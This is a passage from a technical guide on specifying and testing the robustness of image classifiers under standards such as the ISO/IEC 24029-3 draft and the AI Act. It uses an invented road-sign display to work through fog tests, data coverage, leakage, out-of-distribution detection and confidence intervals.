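The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 distinguishes in-domain from OOD robustness. In-domain robustness concerns rare or difficult conditions inside the intended domain, such as background speech for a system that transcribes the German spoken in Germany. OOD robustness concerns conditions outside it, such as Austrian German. Users can learn what to expect outside the domain from tests on Austrian speakers, though such tests do not extend the domain. Familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions also count as OOD. If the system is not equally accurate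 for men and women, its overall accuracy will change when 80% of the speakers are men.

The abbreviation "OOD" can mislead because whether an input is OOD depends on the training data, while OOD robustness in the draft depends on the intended domain. If the intended domain includes fog but the company's training images don't, testing on a foggy photograph measures in-domain robustness even though the photograph is an OOD input.

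The next part of the claim is the property, for which the draft offers four types. Stability means that the output does not change under the perturbation. For instance, the classifier should still answer "speed limit 50" when the camera tilts by five degrees. Sensitivity limits how much an output may change, which suits systems that produce quantities. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), the Spanish agency's guide to robustness, gives the example of an insulin pump whose doses must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits.

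Relevance concerns which inputs influence the output and whether that influence is acceptable. For example, a classifier should recognise a speed limit from the digits on the sign rather than from the trees behind it. Relevance is hard to turn into a pass-or-fail result for a whole domain, because a person has to judge each explanation and the explanations can vary widely between inputs. Reachability applies to systems that act repeatedly, where each action affects the next input. A tester might ask whether a car steered by a neural network can drift from the middle of its lane to the kerb within ten seconds.

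The claim should describe the required behaviour in words rather than just name the property, because AESIA's definition of stability allows the output to change in a controlled way, while ISO's does not.

The claim should also specify whether the answer has to stay correct or only stay the same. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) treat these as separate requirements in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. A classifier that reads a 50 speed-limit sign as 80 in both sunshine and fog is consistent but wrong, so a claim about a speed display should require correct answers. Testing only for unchanged predictions is still useful where nobody has recorded the right answers, because it needs no labels.

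### The perturbation and who causes it

ISO describes two ways to find perturbations. A top-down search starts from the domain and breaks it into parts such as weather, lighting and road conditions. A bottom-up search starts from failures and disturbances observed in real data, such as the pedestrians Uber's operators had met between intersections. ISO recommends working top-down when a project begins, and the bottom-up search can then correct the list of perturbations during development.

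Hu and colleagues started from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards in computer vision. They kept the 954 of its 1,470 entries that could apply to a single image, and compared them with 50 image changes available in two software collections. Forty-five of the changes matched a hazard. An assessor with such a checklist has grounds to ask why a developer left out glare or a dirty lens.

The range of each perturbation needs a unit so that another laboratory can reproduce it, for example "visibility between 100 and 1,000 metres" rather than "heavy fog". Under the ISO draft, testers must examine each perturbation separately where possible and also try meaningful combinations. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) illustrates the need for combinations. It reports a severe breakdown in stop-sign detection when several extreme conditions coincided and a tree obstructed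 the view.

For ordinary disturbances, the threat model is a short statement that the claim assumes no attacker. If the claim covers attacks, it has to describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. The ISO draft counts resistance to adversarial examples as in-domain robustness but has no rules for threat models, so an assessor can borrow the NIST taxonomy's vocabulary. The attacker's access largely determines the right unit for the perturbation. The natural unit is the area covered if the attacker can put tape on a sign, and the change per pixel if they have broken into the car's electronics and can alter every pixel slightly.

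### Measure and test data

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, but some errors can matter more to the user than others. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a video filter for children with a detector of shoplifters. The filter should block every harmful video, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. The detector's operator may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. For road signs, reading 30 as 80 is more dangerous than reading 80 as 30, so the company could add a separate cap on errors that overstate the speed limit.

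The measure also depends on the test data, and the ISO draft describes three types. A common dataset represents a given domain, and testers apply automatic changes to it. Instance-level contrastive data pairs a normal and an abnormal version of each item that differ only in the condition under test, such as photographs of a sign with and without fog. Set-level contrastive data pairs a normal collection with an abnormal one, and the two may differ in size and source.

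Real photographs of fog usually come as paired sets, since few people photograph the same sign from the same spot with and without fog. But the foggy set may also contain more rural or older signs, and the performance drop then includes the effect of those differences. Paired instances avoid this problem, but software usually has to add the fog, and the result may not look like real fog. The draft requires organisations to document and justify their choice.

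### Setting and justifying the threshold

The ISO draft requires organisations to set the threshold before the assessment. If they do not set one when the project begins, they must do so during design and development, taking a baseline evaluation into account. The system passes only if its performance drop is lower than the threshold. With a threshold of five points, a drop of exactly five would therefore fail under the draft but meet a claim of "at most five", so the claim should state whether a drop equal to the threshold passes. It also has to specify how to treat sampling error, for example by requiring the upper confidence limit of the drop, not just the estimate, to meet the threshold.

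In a white paper on European AI standards, Galisai (2026) proposes that profiles for each sector supply the numbers missing from general standards. A developer without a profile can derive a threshold from harm, human performance or a baseline.

Harm gives the most direct justification. Suppose the company's cars meet a million signs in fog each year, one wrong reading in 10,000 leads to a dangerous situation, and the company's risk assessment accepts at most five additional dangerous situations a year (all invented figures). The largest acceptable increase in the error rate is then

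5 ÷ (1,000,000 × 1/10,000) = 0.05

or five percentage points. The calculation is only as good as its inputs. If one wrong reading in 1,000 is dangerous, the acceptable drop shrinks to half a point, and a developer may have little evidence for either rate. Even so, the assumptions are in writing, where an assessor can challenge them.

Human performance is more useful for setting the range of a perturbation. Hu and colleagues showed images to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each image contained a car. They measured how much visible information each change removed, on a scale where 0 means no harmful visible change and values near 1 mean severe degradation. They then looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. They require a classifier to lose no accuracy within the range that people tolerate.

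This is a strict standard. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, lost only about 0.45 percentage points on average under random noise within the human range. With sampling error, the true loss could be as high as about 1.5 points at 95% confidence, so Hu and colleagues counted the model as failing. The limits also depend on the images. On much smaller pictures, people's limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The road-sign company would therefore need its own experiment with signs, and the results would not show how much harm a misread sign causes.

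A baseline is the easiest way to justify a threshold. Tamponi and colleagues recommend measuring performance under standard conditions, then deciding how much deviation to tolerate, allowing less where the risks are higher. A developer can also take the performance of an existing product as the minimum. This protects customers from a worse replacement, but if the existing product is unsafe, the new one can meet the threshold and still be unsafe.

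### Three claims for the classifier

The company makes three claims, each limited to its domain of use. It counts a claim as met only if the 95% confidence limit on the unfavourable side satisfies the threshold. The figures are invented for illustration.

The vague version of the first is "the classifier works in fog". The full version is:

> At each visibility (1,000, 500, 200 and 100 metres), artificial fog lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points and leaves it at 92% or higher. The comparison uses the same 5,000 test photographs with and without fog and assumes no attacker. The limit follows from the risk assessment, which accepts five additional dangerous situations a year.

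The minimum of 92% matters once the company retrains the model, even though it seems redundant because it equals 97% less five points. A new version that scored 80% in clear weather and 78% in fog would have a smaller drop but be much worse. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) similarly argues for joining the two kinds of requirement by stating the required performance together with the conditions in which it must hold.

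For attacks, the vague version is "the classifier resists adversarial examples", and the company replaces it with:

> An attacker knows the model's parameters and defences, wants any wrong answer, and may change each of the 12,288 numbers in an image by at most 4 on the scale from 0 to 255 (ε = 4/255). Robust accuracy on 1,000 randomly chosen test photographs is at least 50% after every attack on a list written beforehand, including an adaptive attack. The company's current product reaches 45% on the same test, and a replacement must score at least five percentage points higher.

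A customer can now see that the promise is modest, since the attacks may succeed on up to half of the images. The claim also does not cover stickers on signs, which change a few areas strongly instead of every pixel slightly.

The third vague statement is "the training data are safe from poisoning". In full, the company claims:

> For at least 60% of the 5,000 test photographs, the classifier's answer is correct and would still be correct if an attacker had altered any 10 or fewer of the 40,000 training images, including their labels. The attacker knows the training method but cannot change the test photographs. The limit is 10 because that is the most images any one outside contributor supplied. The threshold is 60% because, in simulations, the display's comparison with a stored map catches wrong readings as long as at least 60% of readings are correct.

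This claim concerns the training procedure as well as the finished model, because different training images would produce a different model. Trial and error cannot confirm it, because there are about 3 × 10³⁹ ways to choose ten images from 40,000, before counting the ways to alter each one. The measure is therefore certified accuracy, which requires a guarantee covering all these possibilities. The claim assumes that the test photographs stay unchanged, so it does not cover a backdoor whose trigger the attacker adds to them later.

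### Common errors

A precise claim can still be worthless if the developer chose its numbers to fit the model. Suppose a developer measures a robust accuracy of 80% at a budget of 1/255, 55% at 2/255 and 20% at 4/255, then claims "at least 50% at 2/255". The claim is true, but its budget reflects what the model can withstand rather than what an attacker can do. The developer should derive the budget from the threat model before testing, and also publish the results at other budgets so that readers can see how quickly performance falls.

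Some perturbations change the correct answer. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a mirrored "turn left" sign becomes a "turn right" sign, so a classifier should change its answer. In AESIA's example of a system that detects false reports to the authorities, testers randomly change 5% of the words in each report and examine the effect on the output, but a single changed word could alter what the report alleges.

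A pixel budget can also be too large to preserve the label. At ε = 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey square. The classifier has to give all of these squares the same answer, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class. Before testing, the company should show people a sample of images at the limit of the budget and check that they can still name the signs.

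Setting the threshold after seeing the results is the hardest error to detect from a report. If accuracy falls by 6.2 points, a developer can easily find reasons to justify a threshold of seven. AESIA's guide does not rule this out. In its example of a system for promoting employees, the design team sets thresholds at the start, but the accompanying text says that developers can decide specific values during development and need not fix them in advance. The ISO draft is stricter, since it requires even a threshold based on a baseline to be set before verification begins.

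Developers sometimes have good reasons to revise a claim, for instance when drivers report a kind of glare that nobody had considered. The company should then keep the old claim and its result on file, date the new claim, and test it on photographs not used in the revision.

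## Finding the limits of use from the training data

The road-sign company described its domain of use before looking closely at its photographs, so it now has to check whether they support that description. This is how it determines in practice the "field of action" that Hamon and colleagues wanted assessors to establish. The company describes and counts its data, looks for errors in them, tests the model on data from elsewhere, and measures how well the system recognises unfamiliar inputs. It then writes the limits it finds into the instructions for use.

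### What the rules require of the data

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. Providers must consider the geographical and other settings in which people will use the system, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. Davenport (2025), who leads the working group drafting the matching European standard, sets out the text in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*.

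In data engineering, a record is usually complete if none of its fields is empty. In the Act, as *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) points out, completeness also includes representativeness and the coverage of populations. The road-sign company could fill in every field for all 40,000 training photographs and still have none taken in fog. For recruitment software, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 10 into questions such as whether the testing data reflect the country, language and educational qualification system where the software will be used.

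The international series on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259, defines vocabulary and measures. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)*, covers 23 characteristics of data, including balance, diversity, representativeness and similarity. CEN-CENELEC have adopted Part 2 as a European standard. Part 3, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024), covers data quality management but excludes detailed methods and metrics. Part 4, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024), describes a process that includes labelling training data. A company that follows Parts 3 and 4 still has to decide for itself how much data it needs for each condition, such as how many photographs taken in fog.

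The European draft standard for Article 10 is prEN 18284. According to CEN-CENELEC, its scope includes metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026.

Aviation has more detailed guidance. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that requires test data to cover the whole "operational design domain", roughly what this reference calls the domain of use. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first specifications for trustworthy AI, which the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) lists as NPA 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. None of this binds a maker of dashboard displays, but it is the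 best source for a method.

### Counting what the data cover

Nobody can judge coverage from pixels alone, since a list of 12,288 numbers has no entry for rain. The company therefore describes each photograph by attributes that might affect the classifier. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 suggests recording value ranges, categories, expected distributions, missing values and noise. The company chooses three attributes (these and all later figures for the company are invented):

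- lighting, which is high sun, low sun, diffuse light or deep shade;
- weather, which is clear, light rain, heavy rain, thin fog (visibility of 200 metres or more) or thick fog (100 to 200 metres);
- region, which is one of six parts of the country.

This gives 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 combinations. The company counts the training photographs in each and calls a combination covered if it has at least 50. Thirty-one have fewer, so the data cover 89 of 120 combinations, or 74%.

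The minimum of 50 needs a justification. For test photographs, it can be based on the error rate that 50 photographs can rule out. If a model makes no errors on 50 independent photographs, the 95% upper confidence limit for its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. Showing an error rate below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 photographs without an error. No comparable formula exists for training photographs, but the company could take a well-covered combination, train on fewer and fewer of its photographs, and see at what number accuracy begins to fall.

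Some combinations cannot occur, such as high sun shining through thick fog. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) remove these before counting. They worked on a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Two aircraft seconds from their closest approach can collide only if they are at similar altitudes, so the researchers could exclude other cases by calculation. Such rules removed about 60% of the combinations. They required at least one data point for each remaining combination.

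For the road signs, the exclusion removes six combinations, one for each region. Coverage rises from 74% to 78% (89 of 114), although no photographs were added. An assessor should therefore ask for the list of excluded combinations and the reason for each. Stefani and colleagues remove a combination only if it is provably impossible or uncritical, and keep it when in doubt.

The list of gaps is more useful than the percentage. Of the company's 25 real gaps, 18 are low sun in heavy rain or in either kind of fog, six are deep shade in thick fog, and one is deep shade in heavy rain in the mountains. With this list, the company can send photographers out early on wet mornings instead of at random, which would mostly produce more photos of clear afternoons.

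The result also depends on how finely the company divides each attribute. If it merged thin and thick fog into one category, the photographs of thin fog would hide the shortage of photographs of thick fog. Finer divisions create more combinations of attributes, until most combinations contain no photographs. Stefani and colleagues use narrower divisions where a difference matters more for safety. Their method requires values that can be put in order, like visibility, so the regions, which have no such order, would need separate treatment.

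An attribute list can be incomplete. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on software that plans a vehicle's path, describes two coverage measures by de Gelder and colleagues. One is the share of the domain that the recorded driving covers, and the other is the share of the recorded driving that fits the defined categories. If 300 of the company's photographs fit no category because they show snow or a tunnel lit by lamps, the company's list omits conditions its cars have already driven in.

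### Covering pairs instead of combinations

Counting every combination is feasible with three attributes, but ten attributes of five values each give nearly 9.8 million combinations, far more than the company has photographs. A common compromise, which EASA's guidance also anticipates, is to cover every pair of values from two different attributes. The road-sign example has 20 pairs of lighting and weather, 24 of lighting and region, and 30 of weather and region, 74 in all. Ten attributes of five values would produce only 1,125 pairs.

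Covering every pair takes fewer photographs than covering every combination, partly because there are fewer pairs and partly because each photograph counts towards several. A picture of low sun in light rain in the north counts towards three pairs. With 30 well-chosen combinations the company can cover all 74 pairs, so 1,500 photographs are enough to give each pair at least 50. Giving each of the 120 combinations at least 50 would take at least 6,000.

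Checking only pairs leaves fewer combinations to count, but it can miss failures that need three conditions at once. The company has 72 photographs of low sun in thick fog, 12 from each of six regions. The pair meets the minimum of 50, but none of the six full combinations does. Every pair meets the minimum except high sun with thick fog, which cannot occur, so checking pairs finds no gaps in the data. If signs in the mountains have an older reflective coating that glares only when the sun is low and the fog is thick, 12 photographs may be too few for the model to learn this effect. Checking pairs is a reasonable minimum for long attribute lists, but the company should also count full combinations of the few attributes it suspects interact.

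Even full coverage would not show that the model works, because having a photograph for every combination only gives the developer the opportunity to find faults. Stefani and colleagues therefore treat coverage as a precondition for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it. There is also an argument against covering every combination equally. Cotroneo and colleagues, whom Stefani and colleagues cite, choose test inputs according to how often each occurs in use, so the most common driving conditions get more of the testing.

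### Proportions as well as presence

Data can cover every condition but in the wrong proportions. In its guidance, EASA distinguishes completeness (whether the data span the domain) from representativeness (whether they follow the distribution expected in use). In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure representativeness.

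Developers begin with a target distribution for each attribute, preferably based on real data from use. If there are no such data, they turn to a trusted simulation, then to a physically plausible assumption and finally to expert judgement. If none of these is available, they mark the attribute as undefined. They must not derive the target from the training data, because the training data would then match it perfectly, whatever they contained.

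The distance between the two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

Here *P*(*x*) is the share of condition *x* in the target and *Q*(*x*) is its share in the data. The result is zero if the two shares are equal for every condition, and it grows as they differ more. The table gives the result for the company's weather data and for an alternative collection with equal amounts of data for each kind of weather.

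| Weather | Signs met in use | Company's photographs | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 82% | 20% |
| Light rain | 15% | 9.5% | 20% |
| Heavy rain | 5% | 3% | 20% |
| Thin fog | 7% | 4% | 20% |
| Thick fog | 3% | 1.5% | 20% |
| Divergence from use | 0 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

Stefani and colleagues call a divergence below 0.05 excellent and one of 0.5 or more a failure, and they present these limits as engineering guidance, not regulation. On their scale the company's photographs are excellent, although they contain half the expected share of thick fog and leave 25 combinations uncovered. The equal collection fails, although it could cover every combination. The formula weights each condition by how common it is, so a small divergence is poor evidence about rare conditions.

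The conflict is easy to resolve for test data. The company can collect enough photographs of every condition, report accuracy for each, and compute an overall figure by weighting each result by how often that condition is expected in use. The conflict is harder to resolve for training data, because extra photographs of fog may change what the model learns about clear weather, so the company has to test that effect.

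EASA's guidance also mentions the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether a sample fits a distribution, but Stefani and colleagues found it unsuitable for large datasets. Suppose a collection matches the target except that it has 71% clear weather instead of 70%, and 14% light rain instead of 15%. The test statistic is 0.8 for 1,000 photographs and 32 for 40,000. The limit at the usual 5% level is 9.5, so only the smaller collection passes, even though both differ from the target by the same trivial amount. A developer whose collection failed could therefore make it pass by discarding data.

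Their method checks one attribute at a time and leaves combinations to the coverage count. It also works only for attributes that someone has recorded. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a two-year project for EASA, tried a wider range of methods on tables, images and speech. It identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, but found no method or tool that isolated even some of them. The experiments on numerical representations of speech gave no useful results. The consortium concluded that no single method is enough and that experts have to interpret the output. This is a reason to distrust any supplier who reports data quality as one number.

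### Wrong labels, duplicates and leakage

Counting is reliable only if the labels are right. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets. If 2% of the company's test labels were wrong, a perfect classifier would score only 98%, and a measured accuracy of 97% would be hard to interpret.

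The simplest check is to have two people label a random sample independently and settle their disagreements. If the company rechecks the photographs that the model got wrong, it should also recheck a random sample of those it apparently got right. Rechecking only the apparent mistakes corrects label errors that lower the model's score and leaves those that raise it, so the measured accuracy can only rise.

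If duplicates are split between the training data and the test data, a model can score well by memorising them. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during training. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, had duplicates in the training set. In CIFAR-100, a related collection with more classes, the figure was 10%. Software can find such pairs by comparing compressed descriptions of the images, and people can then inspect the closest matches.

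Most leakage is less obvious than a repeated file. The company's cameras take about 15 photographs of each sign as a car approaches. The photographs differ in every pixel, but they show the same sign with the same scratches in front of the same tree. If the company split its photographs at random between the training and test sets, almost every test photograph would show a sign that the model had seen in training, and its classifier would score 99%. The 97% in its documents comes from a split by sign, in which all photographs of one sign go into the same set. The equivalent unit for medical images is the patient, and for forecasts the company should usually test on a later period than it trained on.

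The ISO draft recommends that test data be "semantically independent" of the training data as far as is reasonably practical, but does not explain how to establish this. Davenport lists the same subject in the June 2025 outline of the European data standard. Until a published standard defines the term, an assessor can ask which unit the developer used to split the data, and what a training photograph and a test photograph might still have in common. For the road signs, these shared features could include the camera and the country.

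### Resampling the same data

Even with a clean split, the result depends partly on chance, because a different random selection of signs would have produced a slightly different model and score. Bootstrap resampling and cross-validation measure how much the results vary between selections.

To use the bootstrap, the company draws 40,000 photographs at random from its 40,000, putting each one back before the next draw. Some appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all. The company trains a model on this new set, measures its accuracy, and repeats the procedure perhaps 100 times. If the accuracies vary widely, the model depends heavily on the particular sample. Because each sign was photographed 15 times, the company should draw signs rather than single photographs and include all 15 photographs of each sign drawn, or the results will look steadier than they are. A version that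 needs less computation resamples only the test photographs and does not retrain the model. It gives a confidence interval for the accuracy of one model, but does not show how that model depends on its training data.

In cross-validation, the company divides its data into, say, five parts. It trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served once as the test set. Suppose the five accuracies lie between 95.8% and 96.2%, slightly below 97% because these parts include bad weather. The narrow range suggests that accuracy depends little on how the data were sampled, but it somewhat understates the variation because any two of the five models share three quarters of their training data. Variants include leaving out a single item at a time, which takes a lot of computation, and stratified cross-validation, which keeps the class proportions the same in every part and so helps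 the company with rare classes of sign.

Bootstrap resampling shows less about a model's robustness to changes in the data distribution than the ISO draft suggests, because every resample consists of photographs the company already has. If none of them was taken abroad, no resample will contain a foreign sign. Cross-validation has the same limit, but the draft describes it more cautiously, as giving only a rough estimate and being useful for comparing algorithms. A developer who offers a narrow bootstrap interval as evidence of robustness has shown only that the result is repeatable on the same kind of data.

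### Data from other places and times

The remedy is to test on data collected separately. A series of studies has shown how much this can change the result.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes on which researchers had compared classifiers for years. They gathered 10,000 new photographs from the same website as the originals and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed.

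Part of that drop came from how the team matched the difficulty of the old and new photographs. The team relied on the judgements of paid online workers, and *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that noise in those judgements biased the match. After correction, about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Even a careful attempt to collect the same kind of photographs can therefore change how difficult they are, so a company that measures a drop on new photographs should check whether people also find them harder.

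In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used about 158,000 X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a model on data from two of them. The model's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than one without, was 0.93 on new X-rays from those two systems and 0.82 on X-rays from the third.

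The reason was visible in the data. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, against 1% from the other, and a network could tell which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86 on the combined data. Much of the model's apparent skill could therefore come from recognising the hospital, which was no help at the third. A developer can look for such shortcuts before any external test by training a separate model to predict the source of each item. If that model succeeds and the sources differ in how common each label is, the main model could use the source as a shortcut.

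Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) made such tests easier to repeat with *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. In one, a model looks for tumours in small patches of tissue images. The researchers trained it on patches from three hospitals, tuned it on a fourth hospital and tested it on a fifth. Accuracy averaged 93% on patches from the training hospitals and 70% on those from the fifth. The gap probably overstates the effect of changing hospitals, because the 93% was measured on other patches from the same slides used in training.

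Despite these results, the model with the best ordinary test score may not be the best on shifted data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the shifted test data of common benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. They found such groups, some containing more than half of the shifted data. This shows that averages can hide a reversal, but because they looked for these groups on purpose, it is weaker evidence of how often a developer would meet one by chance. It is still a good reason to report results for each hospital or region separately.

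The road-sign company can do much of this with the data it has. It trains on five regions, tests on clear photographs from the sixth, and repeats this for each region. Accuracy is between 95% and 96% in five of the regions but only 88% in the mountains. The 88% roughly indicates what to expect in a place that differs from the training regions as much as the mountains differ from the other five. It does not measure the finished classifier's accuracy in the mountains, because that classifier has trained on photographs from there. To check the finished classifier, the company then photographs signs in a town it has never visited, a year after the original collection.

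### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Cars will cross the limits of use however carefully the company sets them. The company can reduce the harm if the system detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and leaves the display blank. An OOD detector scores each input for unfamiliarity and flags those above a chosen threshold. The simplest detectors use the classifier's confidence, which can be high even on unfamiliar inputs. Others measure how far an input lies from the training examples in the network's internal representation.

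The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the same quantity as the AUC in the pneumonia study, applied here to unfamiliarity scores. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. If three OOD inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four ordinary ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the OOD input scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

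The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a product uses only one, so the false-positive rate at 95% detection is closer to practice. The tester sets the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of the OOD inputs, then measures the share of ordinary inputs that it also flags. Many papers instead report the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the ordinary inputs. The two versions can give different numbers for the same detector, so a report has to state which it uses.

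The company tests its detector on two collections: advertising boards that the sign-finding software cut out by mistake, and road signs from a neighbouring country.

| OOD inputs | AUROC | Ordinary signs flagged at 95% detection | OOD inputs detected if 2% of ordinary signs are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising boards | 0.97 | 16% | 73% |
| Neighbouring country's signs | 0.80 | 68% | 19% |

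Despite an AUROC of 0.80, the detector can catch 95% of foreign signs only if the display also goes blank for two thirds of ordinary ones. The company decides that drivers will tolerate a blank display for 2% of ordinary signs, and at that setting the detector misses four out of five foreign signs. Most alarms are still false. If 1,000 of a million signs are foreign, the detector flags about 190 of them and 20,000 ordinary ones.

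Detectors typically perform better on inputs very different from the training data than on inputs that resemble it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared detectors on shared tests. For models trained on ImageNet, one of the stronger methods reached an AUROC of about 0.96 on very different inputs, such as pictures of textures, but only about 0.78 on objects that resembled the training classes. The simple method of using the classifier's highest confidence as the score reached about 0.85 and 0.76, so much of the stronger method's improvement was on the inputs that were already easier to detect.

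Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better versions of these methods will not fix the problem. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate cats from dogs. If an aeroplane strongly shows one of those features, the classifier will confidently label it a cat or a dog. The classifier can also have low confidence in an ordinary picture because it is hard to classify. The argument applies to detectors built on a classifier that has learned only its own classes, including most of the convenient detectors. The company could instead use information from outside the classifier, such as the car's position, which identifies a border crossing far more reliably than a sign's appearance does.

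The ISO draft describes OOD detection as flagging inputs "completely out" of the data distribution, which in practice covers the advertising boards better than the foreign signs. An assessor should also require separate results for inputs close to the training data. The developer should choose the threshold using one set of OOD inputs and report results on another, because a detector tuned to advertising boards may detect little else.

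### Writing the limits into the instructions

For each gap, the company can collect more data, remove the condition from the domain of use, or keep the condition and disclose the weakness. Removing a condition from the documented domain has little effect unless a person or a system enforces the restriction. A driver can avoid using the display abroad but can't avoid low sun, so for the weather gaps the company chooses a warning until it has more photographs. The warning should describe conditions a driver can recognise. The coverage figure of 78% wouldn't help a driver, but it belongs in the technical documentation with the list of gaps.

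The company's text reads:

> The display recognises 40 classes of road sign on public roads in this country, in daylight, at 10 to 60 metres, in clear weather, rain, or fog with a visibility of at least 100 metres. Do not use it at night, in snow or abroad. It does not reliably recognise foreign signs as unfamiliar and may show a wrong speed limit for them. Do not rely on the display in low sun with heavy rain or fog, or in deep shade with thick fog or heavy rain, because we have little data on these conditions.

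The technical documentation also needs to state that all 5,000 test photographs were taken in clear weather, so they cover at most 24 of the 114 possible combinations. EASA's guidance requires test data to cover the whole domain. The training photographs include some rain and fog, but the company has not yet measured whether the classifier learned from them. Until it has enough real photographs of bad weather to test with, it has to add bad weather to clear photographs artificially.

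## Testing under noise, bad weather and other ordinary disturbances

The road-sign company can summarise the effect of artificial fog on its classifier in two ways. The performance drop compares accuracy with and without the disturbance. The failure rate of a targeted test is the share of test cases in which a specific change produces an unacceptable answer. Both figures come from the same run of the classifier, but they can lead to different verdicts.

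### One fog test, two results

For a first run, the company takes 2,000 new photographs in clear weather, each of a different sign, and adds simulated fog to them with a visibility of 200 metres. The table shows how the classifier reads each sign with and without the fog. These and all later figures for the company are invented.

| | Right in fog | Wrong in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when clear | 1,830 | 110 | 1,940 |
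| Wrong when clear | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 1,850 | 150 | 2,000 |

Accuracy falls from 97% to 92.5%, a performance drop of 4.5 percentage points. The classifier also misreads 110 of the 1,940 signs that it reads correctly in clear weather, a failure rate of 5.7%. The drop is smaller mainly because the classifier correctly reads 20 signs that it misreads in clear weather, which offsets some of the new errors. If the company had set limits of 5 percentage points for the performance drop and 5% for the failure rate, the classifier would meet the first limit but exceed the second.

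The ISO draft on statistical methods recommends measuring the performance drop especially for conditions outside the intended domain, and using targeted tests for properties such as stability inside it. In practice, the choice often depends on the available data. Measuring a performance drop requires correct labels, but the normal and disturbed photographs don't have to show the same scenes, so testers can use photographs taken in real fog. A targeted test requires a disturbance that the tester understands well enough to produce on demand, and a rule for which answers are unacceptable. A company that has paired photographs should publish the whole table of results, because readers can calculate either measure from it.

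### How far to trust the measured drop

Another 2,000 photographs would have given a slightly different drop. For paired results, the standard error depends on the photographs whose result changed. If *b* go from right to wrong, *c* go from wrong to right and *n* is the total, it is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) ÷ *n* = √(130 − 4.05) ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.0056

or 0.56 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 3.4 to 5.6 points. The measured drop is below the threshold of five, but the true drop may be above it.

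The classifier would pass the ISO draft's clause on performance drops because the clause compares only the measured value with the threshold. It does not meet the company's own stricter claim, which requires the confidence limit to satisfy the threshold. The claim also requires an accuracy of at least 92% in fog. The measured accuracy is 92.5%, but its lower confidence limit is 91.3%, so the classifier fails this requirement too.

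The 2,000 photographs are too few to show whether the classifier is too weak. If the proportions in the table stayed the same, the company would need about 9,700 photographs to bring the upper limit for the drop down to five points. Its 5,000 original test photographs would give an upper limit of 5.2 points if they were independent, but up to 15 of them show the same sign, so the real interval would be wider. A developer who expects a result close to the threshold should do this calculation before collecting data.

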